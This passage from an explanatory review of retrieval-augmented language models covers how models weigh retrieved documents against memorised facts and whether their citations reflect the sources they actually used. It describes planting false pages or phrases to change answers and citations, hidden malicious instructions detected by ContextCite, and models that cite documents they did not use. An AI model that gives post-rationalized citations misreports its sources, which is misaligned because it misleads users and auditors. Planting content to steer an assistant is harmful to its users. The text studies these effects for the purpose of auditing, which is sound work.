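After a model had given its own answer, well-known facts were harder to override. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of page views lowered the odds of following the document by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. The effect was weakest in Gemini, where it disappeared under a stricter statistical treatment. DeepSeek gave neither its own answer nor the document's in about a quarter of these conversations, so its low figures don't mean that it always kept its original answer.

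The second situation involves more than the weights and the document. The model's earlier answer is also in the context, and the model might repeat it simply because it is there. That wouldn't easily explain why documents change answers about famous facts less often than answers about obscure ones, so the weights probably contribute as well. However, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a retrieved document, so they may have had no firm memory of many obscure subjects for the document to override.

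When Jeripity Venkata put "You said" and the earlier answer in the same message as the document, GPT-5.5 followed the document 98.2% of the time. This fell to 84.0% when the answer appeared as the model's own previous turn. If the museum's assistant has already told a visitor that Lind is the director, a staff page retrieved later in the conversation may have less effect than at the start, and an engineer who tests only new conversations would miss this.

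Models also resisted some documents because the claims in them were implausible. Llama, for example, rejected a claim that an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE was the father of the American politician Rand Paul. A model that rejects this claim may still accept a wrong name that is believable.

One independent researcher ran the study, using short artificial documents about facts that rarely change. How often editors revised a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, didn't predict resistance. Marjanović and colleagues (2024), who included changing and disputed facts, had found that a fact's changeability predicted resistance better than its subject's popularity did. A museum's directorship is more like the facts in their study.

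### Model size, fame and phrasing

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated an experiment that Yu, Merullo and Pavlick had run on small models in 2023. In it, a model is given a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London," and then asked for the capital of Poland. The new study tested models of up to 32 billion parameters on 47,299 such prompts covering 218 countries, and on five other kinds of fact.

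Larger models tended to give the remembered answer more often, with a correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance on memory across all the facts. This is partly because larger models hold more facts. Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author of any book in the test, so they had no remembered answer for a false claim to contradict. For capitals and official languages, even fairly small models had the right answer in their weights, so a false claim did conflict with it.

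The country's fame predicted reliance on memory in 17 of the 31 models, but not in the largest, Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on enough text may store rare facts as firmly as common ones. They measured fame by how often each country's name appears in general text, which may differ from the models' training data.

Training after the first, general stage also changed how often models gave the remembered answer, but not in a consistent direction. It made Qwen3 models 12.7 percentage points less likely to give that answer. One version of Mistral's Ministral 3 became 20.9 points more likely to give it, while a version trained for reasoning became 5 points less likely. So an operator who replaces one version of a model with another can't assume that the new one will follow documents from the store as often as the old one did.

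Phrasing could outweigh all of this. With the same model and false claim, changing the question from a "Q: … A:" format to a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of answers given from memory by up to 95 percentage points. Adding 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the claim and the question raised the share of answers that agreed with the claim from 29% to 93% in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, but similar filler lowered it by 28 to 39 points in some Qwen3 and Ministral models. A percentage for how often a model follows its documents therefore means little without the exact prompt.

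### Reasoning over altered documents

In those experiments, the document states the answer outright. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested whether familiar facts also affect reasoning. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions for each. Some answers could be copied from the text, while others required arithmetic, working with dates or other inferences. The researchers then replaced the names, numbers and dates with invented ones, following rules that kept the text consistent. For example, the new numbers of injured and dead had to add up to the new casualty total.

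All nine models did worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed. Across all the questions, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the nine, fell from 95.7% on the real documents to 92.3% on the invented ones, which means it made 1.8 times as many errors. The largest drop was 15.7 points, for a 7-billion-parameter model on questions needing inference. Explicit reasoning raised accuracy on both sets of documents but did not close the gap between them.

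A fully invented document tests how a model handles people and places it has never encountered, so nothing in the weights contradicts the document. To create conflicts, Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell as the share they replaced rose towards half, then partly recovered as the documents became fully invented.

When models failed on the invented documents, they rarely gave the answer from the original article, doing so in 1.0% to 3.2% of failures on reasoning questions. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that models don't usually skip the reasoning and recite a stored answer. The result is less reassuring for a corrected store. A question about an invented museum gives the model little reason to recall Lind, but the Halden Museum keeps its name when its director changes, so a question about it could still prompt the old answer.

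### When irrelevant text suppresses a fact

A retrieved document can stop a model from using a fact stored in its weights, even without contradicting that fact. Cheng and colleagues (2024), whose results Jeripity Venkata summarizes, gave six models passages alongside questions the models could answer without them. The models did not use their stored knowledge in more than 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. For example, a system might name a film's director correctly with retrieval off but fail when the search returns a page about medieval poetry.

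This makes wrong answers harder to diagnose. If the museum's system fails to name the founder of a neighbouring museum, the fact may still be in its weights but suppressed by a poor search result. The auditor should repeat the question closed-book before concluding that the model lacks the fact. Similarly, even if "Lind" never appears while the system has documents in its context, it may reappear when a search returns nothing.

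### Relevance first, then copying

Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, examined Atlas's internals to find out what makes it use a document. They asked it for the capital of Sweden and varied the sentence in its context. Atlas answered "Milan" with a probability of 0.95 when the sentence named Milan as Sweden's capital, and "Stockholm" when the sentence described Milan as the capital of Italy. But it answered "Milan" with a probability of 0.98 when the sentence said only that Milan had become well known in Sweden. The check for relevance is evidently crude. If a page reported that Reyes had given a talk at the Halden Museum, such a model might name her as the museum's director even if she weren't.

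To trace this behaviour, the researchers measured how far the output leans towards the false answer:

$$Y=\log\frac{P(\text{Milan}\mid\text{context})}{P(\text{Stockholm}\mid\text{context})}$$

They then used activation patching to test each internal activation $M$. If $X=1$ stands for a run with the altered document and $X=0$ for a run with the original, the contribution of that activation, called its indirect effect, is

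$$IE=Y(X{=}0,\;M\text{ from }X{=}1)-Y(X{=}0)$$

A large value means this activation alone can push the model towards "Milan". The activations at the word "Milan" had by far the largest effect. In a second experiment, the researchers used an altered document and added noise to the words for the subject ("Sweden") or the relation ("capital"). Restoring those words in the early layers moved the model back towards copying, while the answer word mattered more in later layers. Farahani and Johansson conclude that Atlas first uses the subject and relation to determine whether a document is relevant, and then copies the answer from it.

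Atlas was trained with its retriever, so it had practice at ignoring bad documents. Most chat models that receive passages in their prompts were not trained this way, so the same two steps may not apply to them.

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found a related mechanism in models that process both text and images. They gave each model a false statement about a famous person, building or artwork, then asked a question that identified its subject by name or with a picture. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma 3 12B gave the answer from its weights instead of the false statement in 2% of cases when the question named the building and 83% when it showed a photograph.

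In three of the models, blocking attention between the subject's name and the false statement shifted answers strongly towards the remembered one. Most of that shift disappeared when the researchers also restored the feed-forward outputs from the normal run. This suggests that attention to the document works partly by damping the feed-forward layers that would otherwise recall the fact. With a photograph, the model takes more layers to identify the subject, and the damping comes too late. A visitor who sends the museum's assistant a photo of the building might get "Lind" where a typed question would get "Reyes". The gap between photos and text wasn't universal, and it was small in the larger Gemma 3 27B.

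### Context heads and memory heads

Other researchers looked for the attention heads that determine which source the model follows. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick found particular heads that affect whether a model gives the capital it remembers or a false one from the prompt. Jin and colleagues (2024) identified "memory heads", which mainly promote the answer stored in the weights, and "context heads", which mainly promote the document's answer. Switching off heads of one kind shifted the model towards the other source. If these roles were fixed, an engineer could make the museum's system favour its document store by disabling the memory heads.

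Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, object that the most influential heads contribute to both answers at once, which they call superposition. According to Fouilhé and colleagues' summary of the work, a head can even switch from promoting one source to promoting the other when the conflict changes slightly. The effect of changing several heads together also isn't simply the sum of their separate effects. An engineer who chose heads using one set of prompts might therefore push the model in the wrong direction on another.

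The experiments on models trained with contradictory biographies found the same overlap for real facts. The labels "memory head" and "context head" may describe a head's behavior on one set of prompts better than its behavior in general.

### ReDeEP's two scores

*ReDeEP* (2024) describes a method that uses both attention and feed-forward layers to detect answers that depart from the retrieved text. Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, give the definitions for whole chunks of text. For each chunk $r$ of the answer, an attention head $h$ in layer $\ell$ attends most to some chunk $c$ of the document. The external context score is the similarity of their embeddings:

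$$E^{\ell,h}=\cos\big(e(r),\,e(c)\big)$$

The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction. The method applies the logit lens before and after the layer, and calculates the distance between the two sets of next-word probabilities:

$$P^{\ell}=\mathrm{JSD}\big(p_{\text{before}},\,p_{\text{after}}\big)$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two sets are identical. ReDeEP adds the parametric scores of selected layers, subtracts the context scores of selected heads, and treats a high total as a sign of an unsupported answer:

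$$\mathcal{H}=\sum_{\ell}\alpha P^{\ell}-\sum_{\ell,h}\beta E^{\ell,h}$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from a regression on labelled examples. If the museum's model answers "Lind" with the new staff page in its context, the late feed-forward layers should score high and the attention heads should score low.

Tan and colleagues, who work for a company that sells AI monitoring, tested the scores on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answering questions about financial reports. Unsupported answers tended to have higher feed-forward scores in the later layers and lower context scores. But the researchers didn't find the link between context scores and "copying heads" that ReDeEP had reported for Llama models, so they used all the heads rather than a subset. Their detector caught 90% of unsupported answers, but only 64% of the answers it flagged were unsupported. GPT-5, when asked to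 judge the answers, caught 93%, and 77% of those it flagged were unsupported.

The small model's scores were similarly accurate when used to check answers written by GPT-4.1 mini. They can help catch errors, but they can't show which source GPT-4.1 mini used, because they come from another model's activations and measure how well the finished text fits the document. Even when the scores come from the activations of the model that wrote the answer, a large change in a feed-forward layer doesn't prove that the layer recalled a fact, because these layers also do other work.

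### Copying is easier to induce than recall

In *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026), Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson tried to switch models between their sources. They collected activations while the models processed sentences that answered a question falsely, and sentences that mentioned the same false answer in an unrelated setting. The difference between the two averages gave them a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal space:

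$$v=\mu_{\text{irrelevant}}-\mu_{\text{relevant}},\qquad \tilde h=h+\alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation at a chosen layer and word. A positive $\alpha$ makes the model treat the document as irrelevant, which should restore the answer stored in its weights. A negative $\alpha$ makes the model treat the document as relevant, which should make it copy the document's answer.

Steering worked to some extent in both directions. When the context contained a misleading but authoritative sentence, Gemma 2 2B almost never gave the true answer without steering. Steering raised its accuracy to a peak of 66% on PopQA, the question set that Jeripity Venkata also used. When the context contained a vague sentence that the model would normally ignore, steering made it copy the false answer in up to 34% of cases.

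The researchers' claim that copying is easier to induce than recall rests on the strength of the intervention required and its side effects, although the success rates suggest the opposite. Copying needed a strength of only 3 and worked at the subject, the answer word or the last word of the prompt, with little harm to fluency. Recall needed a strength of 30, worked only at the answer word in the document, and made the text much less fluent. The researchers explain that a model inclined to copy is already attending to the answer word, so the intervention has to break that connection before the weaker remembered answer can emerge. By the last word of the prompt, the model has already selected the document's answer.

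This fits the behavioural tests, in which a large share of answers followed a lone document. However, the models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters and were instructed to copy from the context whenever possible, which may have created part of the asymmetry. The smallest model was much harder to steer in both directions.

### Predicting which source an answer used

An auditor often wants to know the source of a particular answer without changing anything. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a probe for this purpose in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. Earlier probes were trained on cases where the sources conflicted, so they could have learned to recognise a conflict instead of a source. To avoid this, Brink and colleagues gave each model only one usable source at a time.

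A probe learned to tell from a language model's activations whether the model was recalling a name from memory or reading it in a passage. The training examples came from Wikipedia passages that contained names. If the model could recall a name without the passage, the name was removed from the text, so that the model had to answer from memory. If it couldn't, the name was left in, so that the model had to read it. Three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters each needed their own probe.

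The researchers report F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. The score for a class combines the share of its cases that the probe finds with the share of cases labeled as that class that actually belong to it.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles, probe applied to the first word of the answer | F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 |
| New Wikipedia articles, probe applied to the end of the name | F1 of 0.94 to 0.96 |
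| Two other question sets, no retraining | 92% to over 99% accuracy |
| Conflicts between document and memory, no retraining | F1 of 0.77 to 0.81 |
| Right answer placed in an unrelated passage | 0.72 |

A classifier given the text but not the activations reached an F1 of 0.65 to 0.68 on the Wikipedia data, so some of the probe's success may come from differences in wording between the two classes. Transfer to the other question sets is also an easier test than it looks. One set always supplied a passage and the other never did, so a probe that only detected whether a passage was present would do well on both. Brink and colleagues checked this by pairing known facts with random passages, and the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory.

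On actual conflicts, the probe did better than another team's 2024 probe, which was trained on conflicts and scored between 0.64 and 0.76. The newer probe would still misjudge many individual answers. It could help the museum's auditor estimate how often the system ignores its store, but a single reading couldn't show where one answer of "Lind" came from. The probe also needs access to the model's activations, so it can't be used on most commercial models.

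When both the weights and the document could supply the right answer, the probe attributed 87% of answers to the document. If that is correct, a system can answer correctly for months without relying on the knowledge in its weights, and errors in that knowledge will show up only when retrieval fails.

### Ways to shift the balance

The easiest remedy is an instruction to use only the document, which the museum could add to its assistant's standing instructions. All five of Jeripity Venkata's models followed this instruction. It works only if the search finds the staff page, and it doesn't specify which document to follow when the context also contains an outdated entry. Instructions to rely on the model's own knowledge were less reliable. DeepSeek still gave the document's false answer 71% of the time after receiving one.

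Context-aware decoding changes the output probabilities instead of the prompt. The system runs the model once with the document $c$ and once without it, then favours words that the document made more likely:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y)\propto p(y\mid c,x)\left(\frac{p(y\mid c,x)}{p(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose the model gives Lind a probability of 0.8 and Reyes 0.1 without the staff page, and 0.5 and 0.45 with it. Ordinary decoding would still favour Lind. With $\alpha=1$, Reyes scores $0.45^2/0.1\approx2.03$ and Lind scores $0.5^2/0.8\approx0.31$. If these are the only two candidates, Reyes has a probability of about 0.87. The method requires two runs of the model and access to its probabilities. It also doesn't distinguish true documents from false ones, so a planted page naming Moe would boost Moe in the same way.

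Engineers can also intervene inside the network. According to *SEReDeEP* (2025), ReDeEP strengthens the contribution of the copying heads and weakens that of the feed-forward layers when an answer looks unsupported. Weakening those layers could disrupt their other functions. Li and colleagues designed JuICE to handle heads that draw on both the weights and the retrieved document. It selects a set of reliable heads and runs the model twice to separate their mixed contributions. JuICE can push a model towards either source without further training, and Li and colleagues report better results than earlier methods across 11 datasets and 6 types of model.

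Training can make the preference permanent. Longpre and colleagues (2021) proposed continued training as a remedy, and Wu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to choose between its sources. Ordinary training had inconsistent effects in the Qwen3 and Ministral models, which is a reason to measure the result each time. A model trained to follow every document will also follow the bad ones, and unlike an instruction, this training can't be switched off for a single question.

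### When the document is the wrong source

All these remedies can make a system follow its documents more closely, but this improves its answers only if the documents are right. Most of the experiments used false documents, so a model that "followed the context" was giving a wrong answer. In the table above, GPT-5.5 accepted 98.7% of false claims about well-known subjects when it received a single sentence and no warning. An editor can therefore correct the museum's system by changing one page, but anyone who can plant a page can also change its answers.

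Relying too much on documents may also cause more errors than relying too much on memory. Brink and colleagues found that the error rate rose by up to about 70% when the model used an irrelevant passage but should have relied on memory, and by about 30% when it relied on memory but the answer was in the passage.

When the document's answer $d$ and the remembered answer $m$ differ, the better rule is to follow the document if

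$$P(d\text{ is right}\mid d\neq m)>P(m\text{ is right}\mid d\neq m)$$

A staff page dated this March should usually override the weights on who directs a museum, since the weights may be older than the appointment. But a single page that contradicts thousands of training documents about the capital of Poland is probably wrong. Always preferring the same source would get one of these cases wrong.

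Jeripity Venkata suggests telling models to check unverified sources against their own knowledge, though he notes that no one has tested this against deliberate attacks. At the Halden Museum, this instruction could lead a model to reject the new, correct staff page because the name in its weights is still Lind's. To trust the page, the model needs evidence from outside its weights, such as the page's author, its date and a note that Lind's term ended in March.

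## Whether a citation shows the document the model used

Suppose the museum's assistant now answers "The director is Reyes [1]", where [1] links to the staff page. A visitor who opens the page can confirm the name. The museum's editor would need separate evidence to conclude that the model got the name from the page, and so that changing the page would change the answer.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the claim, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the claim. The table gives an example of each combination, for a newer model that was trained after the appointment and so also has "Reyes" in its weights.

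| | The model used the cited document | The model did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| The document supports the claim | The model takes "Reyes" from the staff page and cites the page. | The model recalls "Reyes" from its weights and cites the staff page because it agrees. |
| The document does not support the claim | The model misreads a report of a talk Reyes gave at the museum, concludes that she is the director, and cites the report. | The model recalls "Reyes" and cites the museum shop's page because it lists a book by her. |

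Only the top-left citation is faithful by this definition. Wallat and colleagues call the behaviour in the right column post-rationalization, because the model already has an answer and then cites a document that seems to fit it.

The top right case does little harm to the visitor, who can still check the name against the page, but it matters more to the editor. If Aas later replaces Reyes and the editor updates the page, a model that was answering from its weights may keep naming Reyes. The editor could not have predicted this from months of correct citations.

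### Why checking support is not enough

Automated citation checks usually give the cited passage and the claim to an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text implies another. The top two cells of the table contain the same passage and the same claim, so the classifier has to give both citations the same score. A careful human reader couldn't distinguish them either, because neither the passage nor the claim records how the language model arrived at the claim.

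If a system writes its answer first and searches for supporting documents afterwards, the citations can't be faithful, because the model didn't have the documents when it wrote the answer. Citations that a system writes along with the answer may be faithful, but they aren't guaranteed to be.

Support checks can also be wrong about whether a source supports a claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports a test in which researchers changed the page number in a legal citation from 364 to 371. Page 371 discusses competition between Atlantic City casinos and doesn't contain the words that the citation quotes, but GPT-5 accepted the citation.

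### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations, using questions from Natural Questions. After the model answered, they appended a short phrase that it had cited, usually two to four words, to a different document and asked again. Among the new answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document for it in 12% of cases when that document was a random one, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had previously cited it for something else.

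These are raw rates, so they may include citations the model would have made without the planted phrase. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test in September 2026 using a four-step version that controls for this.

1. The model answers from five retrieved passages and ends each sentence with exactly one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from one sentence, choosing the four with the most characters, and append them to a passage that the model didn't cite for that sentence.
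3. They ask the question again and check whether the matching sentence now cites the altered passage.
4. They subtract the rate at which the model cites the same passage without the planted words.

$$\text{attributable rate}=P(\text{cites passage}\mid\text{planted})-P(\text{cites passage}\mid\text{not planted})$$

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in the context.

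In the main version of the test, the altered passage is one that the search returned but the model didn't cite. The control rate is zero by design, because removing the four words restores the original context, and the model always picks the most probable token, so it repeats its original answer and citations. When the researchers swapped in a passage from an unrelated question, the control rate was 0.2%.

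The control matters much more when the model has already cited the passage for another sentence. If any citation of that passage counts, the raw rate is 79% to 90%, but the rate without planting is 100% because the researchers selected passages that the answer already cited. If only citations attached to the copied sentence count, the rate is 10.6% to 19.7%.

### Three search agents

Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a model to search makes its citations more faithful. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it with reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. The table gives the attributable rates for the main version of the test. The first three question sets draw on Wikipedia, and RAGTruth draws on other web text.

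| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was measurably better than the original model. R-Search was slightly worse on all four sets, though only the difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. Khan and Bhuyan attribute the lack of improvement to the rewards, which never depended on which passage the agent cited and so did not encourage any change in this behaviour.

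The samples were large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven percentage points. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but the test could have missed an improvement of two or three points. The researchers also turned off the agents' own searching and gave every model the same five passages. This made the comparison fair but took the agents out of the setting they were trained in. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model.

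### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan describe roughly one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions as unfaithful, but the test supports a weaker conclusion. Suppose the model cites the staff page for "Reyes is the director of the Halden Museum", and a tester then adds "director of the Halden" to the opening-hours page. If the citation moves to the opening-hours page, the model evidently chooses citations partly by matching words. It may still have read Reyes's name on the staff page both times, because the staff page stayed in the context.

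Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible explanation, that a model told to answer from the passages might cite the altered one because it does contain the planted words. This is hard to believe when the planted words are a fragment such as "Heath Ledger plays the". But if the four words were "Reyes directs the Halden", the altered passage would support the claim and the new citation would be correct. They didn't check by hand how often each explanation applied.

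The test also uses a second answer to judge the first. Wallat and colleagues note that this assumes the extra text doesn't change how the model produces its answer, and that checking the assumption would require examining the model's internals.

A citation that doesn't change doesn't prove faithfulness either, since a model could recall the answer and then choose a supporting page by its meaning. The 14% measures how easily a few words can redirect a citation, so it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of unfaithful citations. It is still a good reason not to treat the citation as a record of where the answer came from.

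### Changing the fact in every passage

A more direct test is to change a fact in the retrieved passages. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took a number from the model's answer, usually a date, and replaced it with a false one throughout the passages. They then asked the question again and recorded whether the model gave the false number from the passages or the original one from its weights, as in studies of context-memory conflict.

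They tested six open models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 13.3% in the largest, and was 15.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory included a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages.

The rates depend heavily on how believable the false date is. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when the false date was two to five years from the original, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the smaller change is the better test. At first, the passages' titles still contained the original dates, where the models could read them. Correcting this cut Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 18.7% to 8.2% at the default distance of 18 to 40 years.

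Abbas and colleagues then ran four entailment models on the answers to see whether weak support would identify those that came from memory. Scores averaged 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. The edited passages contradicted the remembered answers, and among Qwen2.5-7B's 35 answers from memory, no cited passage contained the date in the answer. A good support checker should therefore have rejected those citations. Abbas and colleagues conclude that support checks are inherently unable to detect answers from memory, but the result suggests that these checkers overlook wrong dates, which makes them unreliable for checking correctness too.

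A closed-book test also doesn't establish whether an answer came from the passages or from the model's memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original date without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the edited passages for 191 of those. The model was more likely to answer from memory when it had the fact in its weights, but it still usually used the passages.

The replacement test also creates a conflict between the document and the model's weights that wasn't there in the original question. If the staff page and the weights both support "Reyes", both may contribute to the answer, but the test shows only which one the model follows when they disagree. Internal probes can estimate which source the model used without creating a conflict, but they are wrong about many individual answers.

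### Inside the decision to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, used activation patching to look for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that determine whether it adds a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a one-sentence document that answered it and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same form. For example, the relevant document for "What is the capital of Uganda?" was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The prompt told the model to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

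They measured how strongly the model preferred to follow the answer with an opening bracket, which starts a citation, rather than a full stop. They then used patching to measure how much each activation contributed to the difference in this preference between the two runs.

No single component controls the citation. In the first layer, the feed-forward part adds information to the word "Uganda" in the document, and this information then reaches "Uganda" in the question. The question is the same in both runs, but swapping the activation at that second "Uganda" was enough to restore or disrupt the citation. The model seems to mark the name as one that already appeared in the document.

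Many attention heads and feed-forward parts in layers 10 to 20 then contribute. Disrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring a single head usually recovered only 10% to 30%. This suggests that the model cites only when several conditions hold. Finally, components in later layers, including the feed-forward part of layer 16 and a head in layer 24, make the bracket more likely relative to the full stop.

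A faithful citation should depend on how the model produced the answer, but the activation at the answer word was not among the strongest influences on the citation. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that a separate process may determine the citation from shallow cues, such as matching names, while the model produces the answer. If so, the museum's assistant might cite a page about the Halden's café for a claim about the Halden's director because both mention the Halden.

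The experiment doesn't test that case. Its irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so the model could tell them from the relevant ones by matching the name alone. A document about Uganda's currency would have shown whether the model also checks for the right fact. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produces its answers, so they couldn't establish that the two processes are separate.

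### Turning citation up and down

The researchers next multiplied the outputs of the components they had found. A factor of 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. A factor of 0.6, applied to a smaller set, removed 9 of 13 citations of irrelevant documents. Across the full question set, increasing the outputs produced more correct citations but also slightly more unwarranted ones. A factor of 1.1 gave the best balance.

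On HotpotQA, where an answer needs several documents, scaling the components up by a factor of 1.2 raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. This shows that the components also matter outside the original prompts, but 2.4% is far too low to be useful. Scaling them up also only makes the model cite more, and an induced citation doesn't change whether the model recalled the answer from its weights.

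The patching results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, short prompts with a single document, and questions that share one sentence template. In a real system, the context may contain 20 long passages, several of which mention the museum. Matching names would then be a much less reliable way to choose which passage to cite.

### ContextCite

Another approach ignores the model's citations and measures which parts of the context affect the answer. The simplest way is to remove one entry at a time, as in an investigation of planted entries. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) instead removes random combinations.

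The method splits the context into parts, usually sentences, and keeps each with a probability of one half. It then calculates the probability $p$ that the model would give its original answer from what remains. After repeating this, typically 32 times or more, it fits a linear model:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if part $i$ was present and 0 if it was missing, and $w_i$ is that part's score. The left side is the logit, which isn't limited to values between 0 and 1 as a probability is. The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large scores and sets many of them to zero. This suits the task because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, and it makes 32 runs enough even for a context of 98 sentences.

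Suppose the museum's context holds three passages: the staff page, the old press release naming Lind, and the opening hours. The invented figures below are for the answer "Reyes" and an older model whose weights favour Lind.

| Staff page | Press release | Probability of "Reyes" | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Missing | 0.12 | −2 |
| Missing | Present | 0.05 | −3 |
| Present | Missing | 0.88 | 2 |
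| Present | Present | 0.73 | 1 |

The opening hours make no difference in any row. An exact fit gives the staff page a score of 4, the press release −1 and the opening hours 0, with $b=-2$. LASSO's penalty would pull the scores slightly towards zero. So the staff page makes "Reyes" much more likely, and the press release makes it less likely.

ContextCite is good at finding text that overrides everything else in the context. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions there, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential part more than 95% of the time.

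### When removal misleads

Suppose a loans page that also names Reyes replaces the press release. If either page alone raises the logit from −2 to 2 and having both adds nothing more, removing one page at a time would give each a score of zero, as with two planted entries that agree.

Random combinations partly solve this, because some runs remove both pages. The best linear fit gives each page a score of 2. But it also predicts a logit of 3 with both pages present, when the real value is 2. With $m$ such pages, each one's score is

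$$w=\frac{4}{2^{\,m-1}}$$

because a page makes a difference only when all the others are missing. With five pages, each scores 0.25, and LASSO may reduce this to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn of the problem and suggest holding back some of the runs to check whether the fitted model predicts them.

Tests of attribution methods can hide this weakness. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a benchmark that identifies the source of an answer by masking one part of a page at a time and discards ambiguous cases. The benchmark kept 68% of questions whose answer appeared once on the page but only 37% of those whose answer appeared more than once. A method that fails on repeated facts would therefore look better on this benchmark than in a store with many copies.

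The weights can act as another copy of a document. If the newer model gives "Reyes" a probability of 0.88 with no documents, adding the staff page can't raise it much, so the page gets a low score. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out that a low score can mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its contents. They compared how attribution methods ranked passages before and after a model had trained on related documents. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between the two rankings for Llama 3 8B was only 0.36 to 0.43 across the four methods, which included ContextCite.

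Trinh and colleagues consider this unfaithful, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score regardless of what the model's weights contain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call low scores for supporting passages unintuitive, but attribute them to measuring what caused the answer rather than what supports it. Their position is more convincing if the question is how the answer would change without the page. Even so, a low score doesn't prove that the model ignored the page when it was present, because the model may have relied on its weights only once the page was removed.

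Abbas and colleagues found that ContextCite was no better than chance at identifying which of Qwen2.5-7B's answers came from memory. They suggest that removing a passage reduces support for every possible answer at once, whereas replacing the fact makes the model choose between two answers. The museum's auditor could therefore learn more by replacing "Reyes" with another plausible name in every entry of a test copy of the store. This also works without access to probabilities. Commercial services often don't provide these in the form that removal methods need, according to *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026).

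### Citations in deployed assistants

Audits of public assistants have mostly checked whether the cited sources support the assistants' answers. In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang found that cited sources fully supported only about half of the sentences from AI search engines (cited in Abbas et al.).

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a broader study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems (such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions) in 31%, and major accuracy problems in 20%. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the figures may not describe today's assistants.

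Both studies measured the correctness of citations or the quality of sourcing, not faithfulness. The assessors could compare an answer with its sources, but they couldn't change the sources and ask again. A citation they judged sound could belong in either of the top two cells of the table, and the share of unfaithful citations could be higher or lower than the share of bad ones. An outside auditor can run a small version of the replacement test on a website they control. They change a harmless detail, such as a closing time, wait until the assistant's search returns the new page, and then ask the assistant about it.

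## Models trained to keep facts outside their general weights

Citations are hard to trust because the model's answer may come from its weights instead of the entry it cites. If the museum assistant's weights did not contain the name of the Halden Museum's director, a right answer could come only from the store or from a lucky guess. An editor who changed the entry could then expect the answer to change too. Ordinary training tends to put such facts in the weights, because it rewards the model for predicting every word of its training text, including the director's name, "Lind".

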